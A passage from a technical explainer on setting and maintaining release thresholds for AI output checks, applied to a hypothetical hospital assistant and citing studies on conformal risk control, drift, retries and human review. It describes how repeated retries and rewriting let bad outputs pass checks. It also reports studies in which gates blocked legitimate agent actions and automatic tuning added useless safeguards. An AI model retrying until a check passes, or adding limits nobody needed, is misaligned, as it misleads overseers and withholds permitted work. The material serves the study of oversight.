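The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next output as if it were bad and released. If we also knew that output's label, we could pick the loosest threshold that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 outputs at or below α. The method's threshold is always at least as strict, because the next output's actual loss can't exceed 1. If the next output is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its expected loss is therefore at most α.

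That last step uses *exchangeability*, the assumption that every ordering of the calibration outputs and the new output is equally likely. The Learn Then Test guarantee uses a slightly stronger assumption, that the outputs are independent draws from one distribution. Either assumption can fail once the system is in use. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) adds that any trained model used in the loss has to stay fixed. The hospital should therefore fit the weights of its combined score on other data before it calibrates the threshold.

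The guarantee holds on average over both the calibration data and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so a particular calibration set can produce a threshold with a true risk above α. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested conformal risk control on images of gut polyps, limiting the share of polyp pixels missed to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits were above the limit. Some of that variation comes from the test images, but Learn Then Test is still the better choice for an operator who has only one calibration set and needs confidence in its threshold.

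### Bad among all outputs, or among released ones?

In the example, conformal risk control limited the share of all outputs that are both bad and released, while Learn Then Test limited the share of released outputs that are bad. If the system releases 10% of its outputs, and 2% of all outputs are both bad and released, then 20% of the answers patients see are bad.

An operator can't simply put selective risk into the conformal formula, because selective risk can rise when the threshold becomes stricter. In the first table of ten hospital answers, a threshold of 0.28 releases seven answers, A to G, one of which is bad. Tightening the threshold to 0.24 holds back G, a good answer, so one of the six released answers is bad. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses that can rise in this way, the risk can exceed the method's limit by almost any amount.

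A later paper offers a correction. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, considers the loosest threshold at which the observed selective risk is within α, and shows that the selective risk for a new output is at most

α + 2 max(α, 1 − α) E[K] / (n + 1).

K is the number of positions the threshold can move in the sorted list of scores when one output is removed from the data, and E[K] is its average. With α at 5%, n at 1,000 and an average K of 5, the bound is about 5.9%. K should be small when the score ranks outputs well. Operators can estimate it by resampling their data, though the estimate adds some uncertainty. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion for a fixed list of settings. It finds that control is possible if the calibration set is large enough relative to the list.

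These limits apply to the overall rate of bad answers, not to each answer or each group of patients. Like a low ECE, a low overall rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group, such as answers about children's doses. Staff could test that group separately, but even a 5% limit would require at least 59 released answers from the group, all good.

### A judge with two thresholds

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* applies such a bound to the cascade described earlier, in which a model judges whether an answer is correct, searches the web if it is too uncertain, and judges again. The researchers set the two uncertainty thresholds together, using a Clopper–Pearson bound on the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. They took 2,000 questions from each of four sets and randomly split them into calibration and test halves 100 times.

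The second stage increased coverage. With a limit of 20% on wrong verdicts, the system could accept 5% of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's verdicts on HotpotQA without retrieval and 74% with it. Much of this gain seems to come from the different prompt, although the researchers attribute it to the evidence. When they gave the model the retrieval prompt with no evidence in it, the system could already accept 57%. If retrieval raises the judge's uncertainty, the second threshold can make the system abstain.

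The guarantee has a gap, because the researchers searched up to a million pairs of thresholds and kept the valid-looking pair with the highest coverage. The bound holds for any one pair fixed in advance, but not for the winner of a search. They acknowledge this and report what happens with a Bonferroni correction:

| Questions | Limit on wrong verdicts | Coverage without correction | Coverage with correction |
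|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10% | 63% | 1% |
| PopQA | 10% | 87% | 0% |
| NQ-Open (search queries) | 20% | 82% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 20% | 74% | 30% |

They argue that the correction is far too strict because neighbouring pairs accept nearly the same verdicts. That is probably right, and the average error rate stayed within the limit in every setting they tested. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for 95% of calibration sets, and an average over 100 splits can't show that. Fixing a short list of pairs in advance and testing them from strictest to loosest would keep the guarantee and should lose much less coverage.

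Coverage also depends on how answers are labeled. At a limit of 15%, a larger Qwen judge had 56% coverage on NQ-Open when another model decided whether answers matched the reference, but 0% when the match had to be exact.

A hospital would also have to change what the bound measures. The study counts a confident verdict of "incorrect" as accepted, but the hospital would release only answers judged correct. Suppose the judge labels 60 answers correct and 40 incorrect, and ten of those 100 verdicts are wrong. The error rate is 10%, but if all ten are bad answers labeled correct, 17% of the released answers are bad.

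### From votes to action

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes Conformal Social Choice, a method that uses several agents' opinions to decide whether a system should act or ask a person. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B discussed multiple-choice questions over four rounds. In each round, every model gave a probability for each option, and the system averaged the three models' probabilities.

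The system then keeps every option whose average probability reaches a cut-off, chosen so that the correct option stays in the set at least 95% of the time. With 99 calibration questions, the cut-off would be the fifth-lowest probability that the agents gave to a correct answer. Suppose it is 0.15 and the agents consider three answers for the colonoscopy patient:

| | Stop two days before | Ring the unit | Keep taking the tablets | Action |
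|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents confident | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Release the only answer left |
| Agents divided | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Send two answers to a nurse |

If no option reaches the cut-off, a person reviews the whole question. In the first row, the system would still release the wrong advice because the agents are confident in it.

In the study's main test of 4,158 questions, the agents initially disagreed on 1,963, and on 24% of those they ended up unanimous on a wrong answer. Including questions where they had agreed from the start, there were 586 unanimous wrong answers. The method kept more than one option for 82% of these, which would send them to a person, but it did the same for 32% of the 3,434 unanimous correct answers. If we ignore questions where no option reached the cut-off, acting only on unanimous answers where the method kept a single option would lower the error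 rate from about 15% to 4%.

A simpler rule, which required the top option to have a probability of at least 0.95, did almost as well. It flagged 79% of the unanimous wrong answers and only 27% of the correct ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the benefit of their method is its guarantee and the shortlist it gives the reviewer. For law questions, though, the shortlist averaged about seven of the ten options.

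The guarantee limits how often the correct option is missing from the set, not how often the option is wrong when only one remains. If the correct option is missing for 50 of 1,000 questions and the system acts on the 400 with one option left, all 50 could be among those 400, an error rate of 12.5%. The guarantee also applies only to a round chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover stopping at whichever round first leaves one option.

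### A cut-off or a middle band?

A single threshold is easy to audit and leaves only one number to calibrate. If a patient complains, staff can compare the recorded score with the threshold and see why the system released the answer. But the system treats scores of 0.199 and 0.201 differently, and randomness in the checks can move an answer across the threshold.

The blood thinner answer had a combined score of 0.23 because one of the five extra answers disagreed. If none had, the score would have been 0.18, and at a threshold of 0.20 the patient would have seen the wrong advice. If each extra answer has a 20% chance of disagreeing, all five agree 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so the system releases the wrong answer in about one run out of three. If it reruns the checks whenever it withholds the answer, up to three runs in all, the chance of release rises to 70%. An operator shouldn't keep rerunning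 a check until an output passes, for the same reason that staff shouldn't keep trying thresholds until one passes.

Generating 20 extra answers instead of five would cut the chance of release to about 7%, but would take four times as much computation. Wang and colleagues prove a condition under which noise can't change the agents' preferred answer. If a rerun moves each agent's probabilities by at most 0.05, the top answer stays the same as long as it leads by more than 0.10. Even then, its score could cross the release threshold.

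The alternative is a middle band, in which the system looks for more evidence or asks a nurse instead of releasing or refusing an answer. Chow's reasoning gives the band's limits. Yadav's penalties were 5 for releasing toxic text, 1 for refusing harmless text and 0.5 for asking a person. If p is the probability that the text is toxic, asking has a lower expected penalty than releasing when 5p > 0.5, and a lower one than refusing when 1 − p > 0.5, so the band runs from 0.10 to 0.50. It isn't centred on 0.5 because the two errors have different penalties, a case that *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) also notes. If the penalty for asking were above 0.83, there would be no band.

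Outputs near a cut-off are still a problem with a band, because its lower edge is also a release threshold. With a band from 0.15 to 0.30, the system would never release the blood thinner answer in the example, because that answer can't score below 0.18. A single cut-off at 0.15 would protect the patient equally well, but she would get a refusal, whereas the band lets a nurse answer her question. If the assistant answers 1,000 questions a day, 15% fall in the band and each review takes three minutes, the reviews take seven and a half hours of nurses' time a day.

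For the hospital, a fixed release threshold with a review band above it seems best, as long as nurses can keep up with the reviews. Staff should then test the whole procedure, because a limit on the first decision doesn't cover answers the system releases later. Suppose the system releases 500 answers immediately, 3% of them bad, and another 100 after a second search, 20% of them bad. Then 35 of the 600 are bad, or 5.8%, which exceeds a 5% limit, although the first 500 met it.

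## What goes wrong with a fixed threshold after deployment?

A limit such as "at most 5% of released answers are bad" holds only while new outputs resemble those in the calibration set. If the hospital's staff set their threshold in spring, the limit may no longer hold by winter, when patients ask different questions, the leaflets are new and a supplier has updated one of the models.

### More bad answers to catch

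Suppose the checks and the threshold together hold 80% of bad outputs and 5% of good ones. If a share b of all outputs is bad, the selective risk is

0.20b / (0.20b + 0.95(1 − b)).

| Bad among all outputs | Held | Bad among held | Bad among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 27.5% | 87% | 8.3% |

The gate separates good outputs from bad ones equally well in every row, so its AUROC doesn't change. But a new clinic whose patients take complicated combinations of medicines could move the hospital from the second row to the third, where it would no longer meet a 5% limit.

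The share of bad outputs can differ even more between services. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran agents on tau2-bench, which tests agents that serve simulated customers and change a database under a written policy. Without a gate, agents made a forbidden change in 19.3% of airline conversations but only 0.8% of retail ones. A gate that held back 80% of bad conversations and 5% of good ones would have a selective risk of 4.8% for airline conversations and 0.2% for retail ones.

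A calibrated probability also becomes wrong when the share of bad outputs changes. If that share rises from 10% to 30%, the odds that an output is bad, before any check, rise from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of 3.9. An answer with a stated risk of 5% now has a risk of about 17%. Staff can correct every probability by multiplying its odds by 3.9, as long as the distribution of scores hasn't changed among bad outputs or among good ones.

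To do this, they need to know the new share. They can estimate it from the share of outputs held, h, without any labels:

b = (h − 0.05) / 0.75.

If the system starts holding 27.5% of outputs, the formula implies that 30% of outputs are bad. But the system would also hold 27.5% if only 10% were bad and the share of good outputs it held by mistake had risen from 5% to 22%. The selective risk would then be 2.8% instead of 8.3%. Staff can't tell which has happened without labelling some outputs.

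### The same cut-off on different scores

False alarms can rise because the scores have shifted. Suppose an update to one check adds 0.10 to the combined score of each of the ten outputs the nurse marked. The AUROC stays the same, but a threshold of 0.20 now releases two outputs instead of five. If the update lowers every score by 0.10, the system releases seven, including the wrong advice about the blood thinner.

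An operator should therefore test the old threshold itself after an update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a guard as damaged if its false-alarm rate at the old threshold at least doubles or falls by at least half. A fall counts as damage because fewer false alarms can mean the guard has become too lenient.

Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, applied one cut-off to several models. Their system scored 4,276 answers from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, such as safety, reliability and privacy, with higher meaning better. An answer failed if its overall score was below 7.0. The table gives the share that failed in four of the six subjects and overall:

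| Model | Healthcare | Finance | Legal | Code | All six subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 4.5% | 7.0% | 14.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.3 | 1.5% | 5.0% | 13.5% | 29.4% | 9.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 13.0% | 46.1% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.5% | 17.0% | 31.0% | – | 17.0% |

GPT-5.2's overall figure leaves out code and customer support, where it returned too few usable answers, and this makes GPT-5.2 look better than it should in the comparison. In the four subjects where both models have results, the average failure rate is about 3% for Gemini and 15% for GPT-5.2. A hospital that switched from Gemini to GPT-5.2 and kept the same threshold might hold back more than nine times as many healthcare answers.

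We can't tell whether GPT-5.2's answers were worse or only scored lower, because no people checked the scores, as Verma and colleagues acknowledge. The scores were tightly bunched around an average of 7.45, with a standard deviation of 0.44. If they followed a bell curve, a 0.2-point drop in the average would nearly double the share below 7.0.

Scores can also shift when the users' language changes. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) took 3,017 English posts labelled hateful or harmless and made a Tamil version and a mixed Tamil-English version of each. A small multilingual classifier scored all the versions. The system allowed posts that scored below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to a person. The researchers had chosen these thresholds on separate English posts, aiming to allow at most 5% of hateful posts and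 flag at most 10% of harmless ones.

| Version | Hateful posts allowed | Harmless posts flagged | Posts sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Tamil–English mixture | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Tamil | 0.9% | 6.0% | 63.7% |

The system changed its decision on 26.5% of posts when only the wording changed from English to the mixture. For example, it allowed "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" in English but flagged the mixed version. The share of hateful posts was the same in every version, so it can't explain the change. Staff who tracked only how many hateful posts the system allowed would have seen an improvement, even though reviewers' work doubled and the system exceeded its limit on flagging harmless posts.

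Another classifier, used without further training, changed its decision on 60.8% of posts and flagged 43.6% of harmless ones, up from 2.9%. These figures come from one pair of languages and from software-generated mixed-language text, about a quarter of which the researchers discarded as faulty. Real patients' messages could give different figures. Still, as with dialects, a guard that reads patients' questions could make those who mix languages wait for a nurse more often.

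New leaflets can have a similar effect on a guard that reads retrieved passages. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) measures how often a guard's verdict on the same text changes when retrieved documents are added. The researchers also labelled 150 of the changes by hand, because a changed verdict may be a correction. A hospital could run a similar test by comparing the guard's verdicts with its old and new leaflets.

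### Retries and tuning

When the system withholds an answer, it can generate another and run the checks again. If a bad answer passes 20% of the time and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of five bad answers passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

The effect on selective risk depends on why answers are bad. Suppose every new answer has a 10% chance of being bad, whatever the question. Each try is then a fresh draw, and 2.3% of released answers are bad no matter how many tries the system makes. Now suppose instead that the assistant always answers 90% of questions correctly and always gets the other 10% wrong:

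| Maximum number of tries | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 93.4% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 96.7% | 7.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 10.0% |

Good answers pass almost at once, so most later tries go to questions the assistant can't answer. With no limit on tries, the gate delays bad answers but eventually releases them.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern in computer programs. Models wrote up to 200 programs for each task, and the researchers accepted the first one that passed a basic set of tests, then used a much larger set to check whether it was correct. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because models solved the easy tasks early and the hard ones remained. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit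 was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even ignoring the expense of computation. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by a strong model, even with unlimited attempts. The study covers only programming, but its argument applies to any check that sometimes passes bad outputs.

Checks on text can accept wrong answers much more often than the 20% in the example. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a language model that judged answers to maths problems and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. At that rate, the chance that at least one of five independent wrong answers passes is 87%. *GRACE* (2026) describes a system that generates four answers to a question about a data table, picks one, and tries again if a guard rejects all four. When at least one answer was correct, the system picked a correct one 86.3% of the time. But when all four were wrong, the guard rejected all four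 only 10.2% of the time, or in about six of 59 cases.

The system can also rewrite a held answer using the checks' feedback. Verma and colleagues tried both approaches on the 426 answers that had failed their cut-off. Generating a new answer up to three times without feedback got 49.1% past it, while rewriting by a dedicated model got 96.9% past. However, a separate model rated the rewritten answers 22.3% less useful. The same scoring system both guided the rewriting and decided whether it had worked, so the 96.9% pass rate doesn't measure how many answers improved.

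Tuning also selects for outputs that pass, but more slowly. Suppose staff edit the assistant's prompt each week and keep any edit that raises the share of answers that pass. An edit that makes the assistant copy more of the leaflet's wording will raise the similarity score even if the advice is no better.

*Phantom Guardrails* (2026) studied automatic tuning in which software proposes changes to an agent and keeps any that don't lower a score. Some proposals were safeguards against failures that had never happened. The software kept them because they did nothing and so couldn't lower the score. If each round adds such a safeguard with probability q, the chance that a run has one after k rounds is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. One of 60 runs had one after the first round, and 11 had one by the fourth. A constant q of 1/60 would have given about four, so later rounds must have added these safeguards at a higher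 rate.

An operator should limit retries and measure the selective risk of the answers the system finally releases. If the checks are to pass at most 20% of bad answers over five independent tries, they can pass only 4.4% on each try. That requires a stricter threshold, which will also hold back more good answers. When staff tune the system, they should judge the final version on labelled questions that weren't used to choose the edits.

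### Errors that nobody labels

Suppose the system produces 10,000 outputs a month, 10% of them bad. It holds 1,250, including 800 bad ones, and releases 8,750, including 200 bad ones. If nurses review only the held outputs, they never see those 200. If an outdated leaflet causes another 400 errors that pass every check, the nurses' queue won't change.

The labels from this queue can also only justify loosening the threshold, because the only mistakes nurses can find in held outputs are false alarms. They never find the released errors that would justify tightening it.

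Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose screening test was positive, so the cases the screening missed often go undetected. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) cites Begg and Greenes (1983) for the standard correction, which assumes that the decision to verify depends on the screening result and not on whether the patient is ill. The correction can't work if nobody verifies any negative results.

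The hospital can get the missing labels by auditing released outputs at random. Suppose staff audit 4% of the 8,750, or 350, and find eight bad ones. Each audited output stands for 25, so the estimate is 200 bad outputs released. The system therefore caught 800 of about 1,000, or 80%. Without weighting each audited output by 25, the result would be 800 of 808, or 99%.

Staff must choose the audited outputs at random rather than rely on complaints, because a patient who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain. Staff can audit some subjects more heavily if they weight the results to compensate. For example, they could audit 20% of answers about medicines, counting each as five, and 1% of answers about parking, counting each as 100. The nurses shouldn't see the score while they judge an answer, and mixing some held outputs into the sample helps keep them from guessing which ones passed.

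An audit checks only a sample of outputs, so it gives an uncertain estimate of the error rate. If eight of 350 sampled outputs are bad, the observed rate is 2.3%, but the 95% upper bound is about 4%. If released errors rose from 200 to 600, audits would show the change quickly, but a rise from 200 to 250 could go unnoticed for months.

Im's study shows how many errors people can find by labelling passed cases. A language model judged 2,160 conversations, and two people labelled a sample of 120 without seeing its verdicts. The sample included conversations that the judge had passed, and Im weighted it to represent all 2,160. In an estimated 39.9% of conversations, the judge passed a task that the people considered mishandled. It failed a correctly handled task in only 1.8%. If the people had labelled only the conversations that the judge failed, they would have found only the second kind of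 error. Judging each conversation again wouldn't have exposed the errors either, because the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice.

### What holding costs

A stricter threshold sends more work to reviewers, who may then do it less well. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a person who reviews the actions of a coding agent, such as deleting files. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity C. After that, the chance of catching one at review number n is

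max(0.2, 1 − 0.02(n − C)).

With a capacity of 50, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 60th review and only 20% from the 90th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 actions that a guard had scored:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if all actions go for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
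| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer was less safe than letting the guard approve some of them. Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and no real reviewers took part. The 64% to 72% range isn't a target for a hospital, because two-thirds of the actions in this deliberately hard set were dangerous.

The simulation is more useful as a warning about rising workload. Suppose the hospital's nurses can review 125 of 1,000 answers a day without tiring. When 10% of answers are bad, they can review every answer the system holds, and only the 20 bad answers that the checks miss reach patients. If the share rises to 30%, the system holds 275 answers, 240 of them bad. On Turan's curve, with the bad answers spread evenly through the queue, the nurses would catch only 62% of the bad ones and approve the other 91. The checks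 would miss another 60, so 151 bad answers would reach patients. The real figures depend on the nurses, but staff should plan for the workload on days when more answers are bad.

When the reviewers can't check any more answers, the system has to withhold some. Even when only 10% of answers are bad, it holds 45 good ones out of every 1,000. A patient who gets no answer may use a general chatbot that doesn't have the hospital's leaflets.

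Im also tested gates on agents' actions, and they blocked some legitimate requests. Before an agent changed the database, a language model checked whether the policy allowed it. If the model's answer was no, the agent could revise its plan up to twice. In the strictest of the three versions, the system then blocked the change and passed the customer to a person. Without gates, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations across both businesses.

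The strictest gates produced no statistically significant reduction in forbidden changes. With GPT-4.1 as the airline's agent, nine conversations had a forbidden change only without the gates, and nine others had one only with the gates. With the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, the counts were 11 and four, an improvement that could be due to chance. For the shop's GPT-4.1 agent, the gates turned 17 correct decisions about whether to make a change into wrong ones and four wrong decisions into correct ones, but this difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

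One possible cause, found in the records of individual conversations, is that the checking model read only the first 800 characters of each message. In one case the order's status began at character 950, so the model couldn't see it and repeatedly rejected a valid change. In another, the shortened version left out the step where the customer had proved their identity. The limit cut off 59.4% of the shop's database results but only 27.5% of the airline's, so the same setting can do much more harm in one service than in another. Im confirmed this fault in two conversations and didn't measure how much of the overall result it explains.

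Verma and colleagues had more success with a similar gate, which cut the share of runs with unsafe actions from 10.6% to 7.1% without reducing the share of tasks completed. The two studies used different agents and tasks, so operators can't assume they will get either result. They have to count both the forbidden actions that a gate stops and the valid ones that it blocks.

### Keeping the threshold up to date

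Staff can start by tracking each check separately. If the average entailment risk rises from 0.20 to 0.32 and the average disagreement falls from 0.20 to 0.08, the plain average of the four checks stays the same, even though the leaflets now support the answers less well. Staff should also break down the share of held outputs by subject, language and number of tries. This monitoring needs no labels and can reveal a sudden change within a day, but it can't show whether more answers are bad. It will also miss a leaflet that goes out of date without changing any score.

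After any change to a component, staff should recalibrate before using the old threshold again. If they replace only a check, they can run the new one on old answers and reuse the labels. If they replace the assistant's model, the new model's answers will need new labels. If they update the leaflets, even old answers may need relabelling, because advice that was right last year may now be wrong. Weights fitted on colonoscopy questions may transfer to a related subject, but staff still need to test the threshold there. Recalibration takes time, and a commercial supplier may change a model without much notice. Recalibrating after updates also can't correct for changes that happen gradually between them.

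*Adaptive conformal inference* adjusts continuously instead. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed it for prediction sets, which are ranges or lists that should contain the true value with a chosen frequency. After each prediction, the method updates a setting α_t:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target error rate, err_t is 1 if the set missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A higher α_t gives smaller sets, so the sets grow after an error and shrink slightly after a success. Gibbs and Candès used a γ of 0.005. Larger steps adapt faster but make the sets swing between too large and too small. In tests on share prices, the method, unlike a fixed setting, kept its error rate near the target through the 2008 financial crisis.

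The hospital could update its release threshold in the same way, counting an error whenever the system releases a bad output. With a target of 5%, each error lowers the threshold by 0.00475, and every other output raises it by 0.00025. If the threshold falls below 0, the system releases nothing, so it can't make another error until the threshold rises back to 0. If the threshold starts at 0.20, the system can therefore make at most 0.205/0.005 = 41 errors beyond the target, for a total of at most 91 in the first 1,000 outputs and 541 in the first 10,000, however the questions or models change.

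This guarantee limits errors as a share of all outputs, not of released ones. It also applies only to the long-run average, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes as weaker than the usual conformal guarantee. The system could make no errors for a month and then many in one week. Gibbs and Candès also gave a bound for shorter periods, but *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes that it needs three unrealistic assumptions, such as knowing the size of the shift, and offers a method whose short-term bound doesn't need them.

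The greatest difficulty for a hospital is that the method needs the true outcome after every prediction. A share price is known the next day, but nobody learns whether a released answer was bad unless someone checks it. Staff could check a random 4% of outputs and update the threshold using only those, but it would then adapt 25 times more slowly. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes a way to use partial feedback, such as a user's thumbs up or down, to learn when to withhold an answer. That could work for parking directions, because patients soon find out if they are wrong, but a patient may not notice a wrong dose and give the answer a thumbs up.
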